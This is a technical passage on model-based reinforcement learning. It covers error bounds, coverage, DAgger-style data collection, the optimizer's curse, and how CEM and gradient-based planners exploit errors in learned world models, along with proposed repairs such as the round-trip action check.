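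Many disagreements about whether error grows linearly or quadratically are therefore about how to scale the reward. If a task gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, the error bound grows linearly with the number of steps until it reaches 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives this bound as $\min\{1, H\varepsilon\}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the largest total-variation error in any single step.

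The amount of data needed can depend even less on the horizon. The thesis *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) gives guarantees for the standard method of fitting a model by maximum likelihood and planning in it. These guarantees have almost no explicit dependence on the horizon if the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1 and the transition rule is the same at every step. The proof in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) bounds the error at each step partly by the variance in the value of the next state. These variances add up to no more than the variance of the total reward, which stays small however long the trajectory.

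### From judging one plan to choosing among many

The lemma concerns a policy that someone has already fixed. A planner compares policies and takes the one with the highest predicted value. Call that one $\hat\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is really best. The value lost by choosing $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{model underrates the best plan}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most } 0} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{model overrates the chosen plan}} .$$

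The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted value. (If the search stops short of the optimum, it can be positive by the amount still missing.) Applying the lemma to the other two parts gives the planning bound:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\gamma V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\|\hat p - p\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\|\hat p - p\|_1\Big).$$

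The model must be accurate under the occupancies of both the best plan and the chosen plan. An engineer knows neither occupancy when collecting the data, because the best plan is what the engineer is trying to find and the chosen plan depends on the learned model, including its errors.

The bound is pessimistic because it takes absolute values of the errors, while errors of the same sign cancel when plans are compared. A model that overrates both plans by 30 points still ranks them correctly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* notes that, for a finite list of options, the planner always picks the best one if the model's error on each option is at most $\varepsilon$ and the best option's lead over the next exceeds $2\varepsilon$.

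### Small squared error and large loss of value

Jiang notes that, in theory, the errors of model-based reinforcement learning accumulate only linearly with the horizon, while many methods that learn values directly have a quadratic dependence when they are used to find a policy. Yet model-based methods are reputed to suffer more from compounding errors. Jiang attributes this to the size of the one-step error rather than its accumulation. The lemma measures that error in total variation, and the usual training does not make it small.

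With enough data and a model class that contains the true distribution, maximum likelihood training reduces the $L_1$ error to zero. It minimises the average negative log-likelihood, which equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's, plus a constant for the randomness of the system itself. By Pinsker's inequality, the $L_1$ distance is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, guaranteeing a value to within 1 point out of 100 this way requires an average divergence of no more than about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If the model and the system are Gaussians with the same variance, the predicted mean must be within about 1/5000 of a standard deviation of the true mean.

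According to Jiang, very few deep-learning systems use likelihood with a stochastic model. Chua and colleagues' Gaussian networks do, but it is more common to make a deterministic prediction and measure its squared error. If the system is deterministic too, total variation, like the KL divergence, is the same for a small error as for a large one, because the $L_1$ distance is 2 whenever the prediction is not exactly right. Fan and Ramadge raise the same objection to a 2019 analysis by Janner and colleagues, whose bounds hold for random transitions but whose experiments ran in a deterministic simulator. As practical evidence, Jiang cites Talvitie's work on Shooter, where models produced images that the game never shows, whereas a model with a small total-variation error would produce real images most of the time.

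What can rescue squared error is a smooth value function. In the deterministic case $\delta$ is simply $\hat V(\hat f(s,a)) - \hat V(f(s,a))$, the difference in value between the predicted next state and the real one. If $\hat V$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big\|\hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)\big\| ,$$

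and the average distance is never more than the square root of the mean squared error. For a robot on open ground, where a metre of displacement is worth 5 points at most, an average error of 1 cm per step changes the predicted value by no more than 5 points at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Now suppose the robot is walking along a cliff. At one step, its true next position is half a centimetre beyond the edge, but the model predicts a position half a centimetre inside it. The squared error is 0.0001 square metres, the same as for a 1 cm error on open ground, but the predicted state is worth nearly 100 and the real one is worth nothing. Because value drops by 100 within a centimetre, $K$ is at least 10,000 per metre, and the bound is 9,900. One such error early in the trajectory is enough to lose almost all the value. Lowering the average squared error over the whole terrain may not correct this error,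 since few recorded steps are near the edge.

Edges of this kind are common in robotics. Fan and Ramadge argue that the value function is generally unlikely to be smooth, because a small push to the leg of a robot at the limit of its balance can make the robot fall and lose all later reward. They add that even a finite $K$ may be proportional to the horizon, which makes the apparently linear bound quadratic again.

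The smoothness that matters here is that of $\hat V$, the value in the model. Jiang considers this an advantage because the engineer has the model and can examine it. However, if the model omits the cliff, $\hat V$ is perfectly smooth, and the mistake appears elsewhere in the lemma, as a large prediction error when the real robot starts to fall.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive smoothness of value from smoothness of the system, the reward and the policy. If $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the corresponding Lipschitz constants and $\varepsilon$ is the largest one-step error, the error in value is at most

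$$\frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\;\varepsilon ,$$

provided that $\gamma L_f (1+L_\pi) < 1$. They tested this in 525 artificial configurations. The bound held in all of them and was almost exactly attained in a few, but at the median it was about 65 times the real error. The condition is also severe. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_f = 1$, it allows only policies whose action changes by about a hundredth of the change in state, which rules out nearly every useful feedback controller. Timor and colleagues leave the case where the condition fails as an open question.

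Linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost have none of these difficulties. In these systems, minimising squared error is the same as maximising likelihood, and value is a quadratic function of the state, so it has no abrupt jumps. Jiang cites them as a setting where model-based methods work in theory and in practice. But even in these systems, a model with a very small squared error can produce a controller that fails.

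### Accurate on the data, wrong for the plan

Consider a system with one state variable and one action:

$$x' = 1.2\,x + u .$$

Without control, $x$ moves 20% further from zero at each step. An engineer records the system in short trials, using random actions $u$ with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The fitted model has the right coefficient for $x$ but an input gain of 0.5 instead of 1, so it predicts that the next state is $1.2x + 0.5u$. The prediction is off by $0.5u$, which adds $0.25 \times 0.01^2 = 0.000025$ to the mean squared error.

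A one-step planner that wants to bring $x$ to zero solves $1.2x + 0.5u = 0$ and gets $u = -2.4x$. According to the model, the next state is exactly zero. In the true system it is

$$x' = 1.2\,x - 2.4\,x = -1.2\,x .$$

From $x = 1$ the state goes to $-1.2$, then $1.44$, then $-1.73$, and after 20 steps it is 38 away from zero. Without control, it would have moved away from zero just as fast.

The planner's first action, $-2.4$, is 240 standard deviations from the average action in the data. The model's squared error there is 1.44, which is 57,600 times the error the wrong gain caused on the data. The estimated gain can easily be this wrong. If the recorded next states contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate still has a standard error of 0.5 after 400 recordings. The wrong gain raises the loss only 0.25% above the level due to noise, which is too little to notice on a training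 curve.

A harmful error and a harmless one can also have the same loss. A model with a gain of 1.5 has the same squared error as the one with 0.5, but its planner chooses $u = -0.8x$, so the true system follows $x' = 0.4x$ and settles quickly. This controller undercorrects when the model overestimates the effect of an action and overshoots when the model underestimates it.

The usual way to express the mismatch is a coverage coefficient. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data. For a policy $\pi$, the coefficient is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the data contain it:

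$$c^\pi = \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\|\hat p - p\|_1 \le c^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\|\hat p - p\|_1 .$$

Suppose a plan spends 20% of its time in a region that supplies 0.1% of the data. The coefficient is then at least 200. If an average $L_1$ error of 0.001 on the data comes entirely from that region, the average error along the plan is 0.2. In the scalar example the coefficient is infinite, because the controller takes one exact action in each state while the data distribution is spread over a continuous range of actions.

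Putting the coefficients into the planning bound gives the result of Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Written for rewards, and for a search that finds the optimum in the model, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{c^{\hat\pi} + c^{\pi^*}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\|\hat p - p\|_1 .$$

Ross and Bagnell show that some systems attain this bound exactly, so losses this large can occur. They consider a large $c^{\pi^*}$ unavoidable when the data hardly cover the states that good policies visit, because no method can learn what happens there. A large $c^{\hat\pi}$, by contrast, arises only because the planner ends up in unexpected states. They expect this to happen in practice, because the model may make a region with little data look far better than it is, and the planner then heads for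 it. When $\hat\pi$ is not known in advance, the safest choice is often to spread the data evenly over all states and actions, but the coefficients then grow with the size of the whole state-action space.

### Collecting data with the planner's own policy

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to find out where the planner goes and collect data there. They adapt a method called Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), which came from imitation learning:

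1. Fit a model and compute the best policy in it.
2. Collect new transitions from the real system, half by running that policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, for instance an expert's behaviour.
3. Add them to all earlier data, refit the model and return to step 1.

Half of the new data now come from $\hat\pi$ itself, so the model's error under $\hat\pi$ enters the bound without a coefficient. The bound for the best policy found over all rounds contains only the coefficient $c^{\pi^*}$. Its error term is the average over rounds of each model's error on the data that its own policy helped to collect. With more rounds, this average approaches the error of the best single model for all the data. The true system does not have to be in the model class. Either the method finds a good policy, or no model in the class fits the combined data well and the engineer needs a better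 class.

In the scalar example, one round is enough. A single step of the bad controller from $x = 1$ yields the transition $(1, -2.4, -1.2)$. Because the action is large, this transition gives a regression as much information about the gain as 57,600 of the original ones. Even with noise of 0.1, it determines the gain to within about 0.04.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. For hovering, every method received 100 new transitions per round. They tried three exploration distributions: random points near the desired trajectory, an expert controller, and the same expert with added noise. DAgger learned to hover well with all three. A method that drew all its data from the exploration distribution succeeded with only one of them in each version of the task. An earlier procedure, which used expert data in the first round and the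 planner's own data afterward, improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attribute the stall to the lack of further exploration, which is why they keep the two halves equal. DAgger also outperformed the expert at hovering. The expert relied on a linear approximation accurate only close to the hover position, and noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that position.

Nagabandi and colleagues use a similar method when they run the planner and retrain the model on its trajectories. With all such methods, someone has to run the controller $u = -2.4x$ on the real system to discover that it is bad, a drawback that is easy to miss when the helicopter is simulated.

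### A model that is wrong in one place

Running the planner's policy exposes plans whose value the model overestimates, but not good plans whose value it underestimates, because the planner never tries them. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows how much damage this can do. Its example is a model that is correct for every state-action pair except one, and the learner does not know which. In the worst case, this model saves none of the work of learning from scratch, and the number of real trials needed still grows with the number of states.

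In a grid world where a long wall with a single gate separates the agent from a reward, a learned model might omit the gate but get everything else right. No policy earns any reward in this model, so all policies have the same value. The agent has to test the wall piece by piece, just as it would without a model. In the planning bound, the error under the occupancy of $\hat\pi$ may well be zero, in which case the whole loss comes from the error under the occupancy of $\pi^*$, which passes through the gate.

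Jiang's condition requires the best value in the model to be at least the true best value, and to remain so after any subset of the model's errors is corrected. A high predicted reward alone does not help. A model that puts a gate in the wrong place predicts a high reward, but once the agent has tried that gate and corrected the mistake, the model has a wall with no gate. A model with the real gate and a few imaginary ones would satisfy the condition.

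Under this condition a simple algorithm works. The agent runs the model's best policy and compares the reward with the prediction. If the reward falls short, the agent keeps running the policy and records the outcomes until it has enough samples of some state-action pair to replace the model's prediction for that pair. Then it plans again. The number of trials depends on how many pairs are wrong, on the horizon $H$ and on the permitted loss $\varepsilon$, but not on the number of states. The agent must alternate between planning with the model and acting in the system, since Jiang also proves that no method can achieve this with data all collected beforehand. The bound on the number of trials is still far from practical, because it grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^3$. For ten steps and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum reward, this comes to ten million trials before counting any other factors.

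### Good plans from inaccurate models

A model can produce useful plans without being accurate everywhere. In the scalar example, every estimated gain between about 0.55 and 6 gives a controller that brings the state to zero. The controller therefore still works if the model overestimates the gain by a factor of five, but not if it underestimates the gain by a factor of two.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, make the general case against the sceptics. They go back to a bound that Ward Whitt published in 1978, well before the simulation lemma. Let $\tilde V$ be the best achievable value in the model, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that achieves it. Then in every state

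$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{s,a}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'\mid s,a) - \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\tilde V(s')\Big| .$$

The model only has to predict the expected value of the next state under $\tilde V$. If the right-hand side is zero, $\tilde V$ satisfies the equation that defines the best value in the true system, so it is the true best value, and $\hat\pi$ is optimal even if the model gets all other features of the next state wrong. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári call this "a major, unexpected win for model-based RL".

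The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the maximum still runs over all states and actions. In the grid world, the gate alone makes this maximum large, because in the model the agent stays in front of the wall, where $\tilde V$ is zero, while in reality it reaches the other side, where $\tilde V$ is high. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also derive bounds that average the error over states instead. One needs a coefficient for the mismatch between distributions, but that coefficient depends only on the policy the planner computed. Another avoids this coefficient, but it measures the model's error on the true value functions, which the engineer does not know, and part of that error is still a maximum.

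The sceptics' objection about accuracy over states has an answer in the planning bound, which includes only the states that the best and the chosen policies visit. In a large system, these may be a tiny fraction of all states. Dann and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating a model's accuracy on the region that near-optimal policies, and policies that exploit the model's errors, can reach. The size of that region depends on the planner. A planner that stays close to the recorded behaviour needs an accurate model only there, but one that searches widely can end up in whichever states the model overestimates most.

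## How a planner's search finds the model's mistakes

A planner that keeps the plans with the highest predicted values tends to keep plans whose values the model overestimates. This is usually called model exploitation. It can occur even when the model underestimates values as often as it overestimates them.

### The best-looking of many plans

Suppose a planner compares $N$ plans. Plan $i$ has true value $J_i$ and predicted value $\hat J_i = J_i + \epsilon_i$, and the errors $\epsilon_i$ average zero. For a plan that someone picks in advance, the prediction is therefore right on average. Let $b$ be the plan that is truly best, and $c$ the plan with the highest prediction, which the planner chooses. Then

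$$\hat J_c - J_c \;\ge\; \hat J_c - J_b \;\ge\; \hat J_b - J_b .$$

The left inequality holds because $J_b \ge J_c$, and the right one because $\hat J_c \ge \hat J_b$. The model's errors do not affect which plan is truly best, so the last difference averages zero. The average overrating of the chosen plan is therefore at least zero, and in practice it is nearly always positive. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. James Smith and Robert Winkler described and named the effect in 2006.

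The overrating is largest when all the plans are equally good. If the errors are also independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the overrating is the expected maximum of the $N$ plans' errors, which is $0.85\sigma$ for 3 plans and $1.54\sigma$ for 10. For larger $N$, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula $(0.2069 \ln\ln N + 0.942)^4\,\sigma$. This is about $2.5\sigma$ for 100 plans, $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000, and $3.8\sigma$ for the 9,000 candidates in one CEM search on Wall.

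When every plan is worth the same, the agent loses nothing by choosing an overrated one, though its prediction is wrong. When the true values differ, the overrating shrinks, but the agent can lose value by choosing the wrong plan. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of $\sigma$, the average overrating is $0.54\sigma$ and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With a spacing of $2\sigma$, these become $0.21\sigma$ and 92%. For a fixed set of $N$ candidates, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show that choosing by prediction loses at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ on average. CEM draws its later candidates near earlier ones that scored well, so these results are only a rough guide to its behaviour.

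If the true values are also normal, with standard deviation $\tau$, a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. With $\tau = \sigma$ and 1,000 plans, the chosen plan looks $4.6\sigma$ better than average but is actually $2.3\sigma$ better. Comparing more plans still helps here, because the real advantage grows along with the error.

A wider search becomes harmful when the model's errors are much larger for some plans than for others. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 familiar plans perfectly, and their values have a standard deviation of 1, so the best is worth about 3.2 more than the average. Now add one unfamiliar plan of average value, whose predicted value has an error with a standard deviation of 5. It looks better than all the familiar plans about one time in four. With ten such plans, at least one looks better than all the familiar plans about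 95% of the time, and the agent then gets an average result instead of one worth 3.2 more.

Selection is a separate problem from compounding error and poor coverage. Compounding error grows along a rollout however the actions were chosen, whereas selection can mislead even a planner that looks only one step ahead. Poor coverage makes errors large in some regions, but the model may underrate a randomly chosen plan there as easily as overrate it. Compounding error and poor coverage both increase $\sigma$, and selection then turns the larger errors into a bias towards optimism.

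### An early demonstration on a simulated reactor

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues planned the control of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below a limit. They trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps recorded under a conventional controller, then optimised a 300-step plan with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor's trajectory departed from the predicted one, and the pressure exceeded its limit. Boney and colleagues compare such planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image until a classifier mislabels it, with the planner in the role of the attacker and the agent's own model in the role of the classifier.

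The researchers expected better optimisers to be more vulnerable to the model's errors, and their results on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, fit this. With well-trained models, the cross-entropy method (CEM) earned an average reward of about 11,000 per episode. Gradient descent on the same models failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. On a cartpole, which has a single action variable, neither planner noticeably exploited the model's errors.

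Their remedy was a second network, a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove artificial noise from recorded states and actions. It makes large corrections to unfamiliar trajectories, so the planner subtracts the size of the correction from the predicted reward. On Half-cheetah, gradient descent with this penalty reached a reward of about 12,800. CEM's reward rose to about 13,000, but the gain was smaller than the spread of the results. The reactor also reached its targets, much faster than under the conventional controller. But the penalty also discourages exploration. When the team used it throughout training, the agent learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten.

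### Gradient descent and the model-simulator gap

Let $\epsilon = C - \hat C$ be the amount by which the model underestimates a plan's cost. The direction in which gradient descent changes an action is then

$$-\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial C}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial \epsilon}{\partial a},$$

as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write it. The first term lowers the real cost and the second increases the underestimate. They planned for a four-legged robot in a maze and executed the plans from 720 saved states. The real distance to the current subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 gradient steps, but was 23.4 after 90. The underestimate meanwhile rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

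Agrawal and colleagues call $C - \hat C$ the model-simulator gap. They measured it for DINO-WM on 50 new trajectories in PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a goal in a maze. The gap grew as the search went on with gradient descent, but there was practically no gap with CEM. They considered two explanations for the failure of gradient descent and designed a fine-tuning method to address each.

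One explanation is poor coverage. In online fine-tuning, the planner uses gradient descent to plan between the two ends of a recorded trajectory, the simulator executes the plan, and the model trains on what actually happened. This is the DAgger idea that Ross and Bagnell applied to their helicopter. The other explanation is that the predicted cost changes too erratically with the actions for gradients to be useful. Adversarial fine-tuning addresses this without a simulator, by training on small changes to the recorded inputs that increase the model's error the most:

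$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \big\| \hat f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2\right].$$

The changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ have a fixed maximum size, and a single gradient step finds approximately the worst pair. Because the target $z_{t+1}$ stays the same, the model learns to give similar predictions for similar inputs, which smooths the predicted cost. A different action leads to a different state, so the target is slightly wrong and the changes have to be small. Large changes to the latent state reduced success on Wall.

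These are the success rates over 50 trajectories per task, with replanning:

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After online fine-tuning | After adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Agrawal and colleagues also plotted the predicted cost on Push-T over a grid of action sequences. Adversarial fine-tuning removed many local minima from this surface. Online fine-tuning left it about as rough as before and did not reduce the gap between the model and the simulator. They conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient-based planning viable.

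That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Online fine-tuning made only one pass over 500 to 6,000 corrected plans, yet it raised success on PointMaze by 20 points. Even after the errors found by one search are corrected, the next search can still find others. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for this kind of data collection applies to the best policy over many rounds.

Starting from sensible actions and taking only a few gradient steps requires less computation. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded trajectories to propose action sequences for a given goal. They then refined the proposals, with a penalty for moving far from the originals, and used the unchanged model to choose among the results. On the robot maze, success was 84% without refinement, 95% after two gradient steps and 91% after twenty.

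### How CEM loses plans it has already found

CEM can also drift towards the model's errors, even though it doesn't follow a gradient. Tian and colleagues executed its plan after every iteration of the search, each time from the same starting state. With DINO-WM on Wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 and to 28% in a search of 60 iterations. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the real cost began to rise after iteration 11. With LeWorldModel, success fell less, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, and from 80% to 77% on Two-Room.

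Their explanation is that model error makes up a growing share of the differences in predicted cost between candidates. On Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their real costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. In the normal example above, the share that also appears in real costs is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. It falls if the remaining candidates become more alike in quality while the errors in their predictions stay large.

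Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems for which the plan from some earlier iteration succeeds but the final plan fails. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The models include JEPA-WM, another released latent world model. The last column of the table gives the success rate with a repair explained below.

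| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% (75 of 111) | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% (64 of 122) | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% (64 of 137) | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% (35 of 110) | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% (25 of 151) | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% (25 of 152) | 64% | 79% |
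| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% (15 of 104) | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | CEM | 8% (15 of 178) | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | CEM | 7% (12 of 165) | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | MPPI | 7% (13 of 185) | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% (3 of 48) | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% (0 of 46) | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% (0 of 50) | 100% | 92% |

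(For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the mean of its final distribution, and the success rates are for a plan sampled from it.)

The adversarial rate overstates the loss that stopping the search early could recover. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems (82%) at some iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56%. The 82% figure counts a problem as solved if any of the 30 plans works, which means choosing the best plan in hindsight. Still, in all 61 Wall problems where the comparison was possible, the failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one.

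The table also resolves an apparent conflict with Agrawal and colleagues, who describe CEM as more robust to model error than gradient descent. They measured the gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found no adversarial plans from CEM. That robustness does not carry over to Wall, because it depends on each model's errors. Agrawal and colleagues report 82% for CEM on Wall, but they replanned after every model step, which can hide the failure of a single search.

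### When more search helps

A search can fail because the model misjudged the plans or because the planner never tried a good one. Jia and colleagues separate these cases by computing the predicted cost of a known solution. If that cost is lower than the cost of every recorded candidate, they call it a search failure, and otherwise a scoring failure.

On Wall, they found that a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than CEM's best final candidate in 19 of 25 failures. This is compatible with the evidence that CEM abandons good plans because the model gives bad ones a lower predicted cost. CEM may give up a clumsy successful plan for a failing one with a lower predicted cost, even though a cleaner successful plan would have a lower predicted cost than either. Calling this a "search failure" does not show that a larger search would find the cleaner plan. When Tian and colleagues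 tripled the number of candidates per iteration, success on Wall rose only from 39% to 45%, which may be due to chance.

The results on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, are clearer. In all 67 of CEM's failures with DINO-WM, at least one candidate had a predicted cost no higher than the known solution's. Jia and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the planning cost separates successful plans from failed ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random successful plan has a lower cost than a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.94 when they computed the cost from the frames that the simulator actually reached, but 0.54 when they computed it from the predicted features. The goal distance was therefore a good measure of success, but errors in the predictions made it almost useless for planning.

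Quadrupling CEM's population had different effects on these tasks. On Push-T, where most failures were search failures, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. (With JEPA-WM they rose from 27 to 34, a difference that could be chance.)

To check whether the model's errors, rather than the tasks, caused the difference, Jia and colleagues stored the Push-T model's weights with less numerical precision and changed nothing else. At 4 bits per weight, the share of scoring failures with DINO-WM rose from 22% to 91%.

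When a model's choices are this unreliable, ignoring the model can work better. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, executing the average of the 30 most similar recorded action sequences succeeded 127 times, while letting a model choose one of the same 30 succeeded at most 87 times. But averaging depends heavily on knowing where the robot's hand should end up. Without the hand's goal position in the search for similar recordings, averaging succeeded only 13 times.

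### Wrong position labels on Wall

Much of DINO-WM's trouble on Wall comes from the mislabelled training positions mentioned earlier. In the camera frames, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learns both rates, so the position it predicts changes only half as much as it should. Its validation loss looks normal because the model reproduces the labels it was given. The planner therefore chooses actions that are too large, as the controller did in the scalar example with an estimated gain of 0.5.

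Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator. CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82%, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning with the original labels gave a success rate of only 42% on 50 problems, so the extra training does not explain the gain. The highest rates in the table therefore reflect a consistent error in one dataset, which is easier to exploit than random errors. They don't reliably indicate how often CEM fails on other tasks.

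One way to try to prevent such plans is to limit every action to the range seen in training. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside that range before the limit was applied. The adversarial rate stayed at 16% because the planner could still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

### Why the model's predictions do not reveal bad plans

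Tian and colleagues next tried to detect adversarial plans before executing them. They took problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and tested how well various scores separated its later plans that still worked from those that failed. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the size of the planned actions reached 0.63 on Wall, where many of the actions were too large, but at most 0.56 on Cube.

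These scores fail because the search has already selected plans with good predicted outcomes. The model predicts that adversarial and successful plans will both end in a realistic state close to the goal, so a detector that examines only that state has little information to tell them apart.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how much a model's ability to pick the best plan depends on where the plans come from. At each of 300 states in the robot maze, they executed eight recorded action sequences and eight found by gradient search, then compared the real outcomes with one frozen model's predictions. The model picked the best recorded sequence 27% of the time, about twice as often as chance. For the sequences found by gradient search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance.

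### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a repair, the round-trip check, which compares the predicted states with the actions that are supposed to produce them. A small network $g$ is trained on recorded data to infer the action between two consecutive latent states. During planning, $g$ infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises candidates whose actions differ from the inferred ones.

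The models in this experiment predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. On Two-Room, a network could infer the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but its guesses for the individual actions were no better than their average. The check therefore compares only the sums. With $s(a_t)$ for the sum of block $t$ and $H$ for the number of blocks, the mismatch and the new planning cost are

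$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2, \qquad \tilde C(a) = \hat C(a) + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\hat C)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}\,r(a).$$

The two standard deviations, taken over the current candidates, put both terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The check only has to penalise adversarial candidates enough more than good ones to reverse the model's mistaken ranking, so it can miss some bad plans.

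On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate with DINO-WM from 39% to 76% and lowered its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without correcting the labels. Three alternatives gave lower success rates than the check. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 56%, penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of five models gave 61%, and comparing individual actions instead of sums, as the earlier method ACID does, gave 64%. The check added at most about 3% to planning time.

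The check brought no significant gain for any of the six combinations with an adversarial rate of 8% or less, and with JEPA-WM on Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52%. An engineer therefore has to measure the adversarial rate first, by executing bad plans in a simulator or on the real system. Tian and colleagues suggest doing this on about 50 separate problems. The check also works less well when the effects of actions are not additive. On Reacher, where the actions are joint torques, success rose only from 37% to 41%.

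A plan can also be consistent with its own prediction and still be wrong. If a model predicted that the agent would pass through a solid wall at normal speed, the inferred actions could match the planned ones at every step, so the check would add no penalty.

With replanning, the check raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before CEM's plans get worse, and then replans.

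## What replanning and shorter horizons correct

Replanning can make a wrong model good enough, because each new plan starts from the state the system actually reached after the last error. In the scalar system from earlier, $x' = 1.2x + u$, suppose the engineer estimates the input gain as 1.1 instead of 1. To bring the state from $x = 1$ to zero, the planner solves $1.2 + 1.1u = 0$ and gets $u = -1.09$. The model predicts that the state will then be zero and stay there, so all later actions in the plan are zero.

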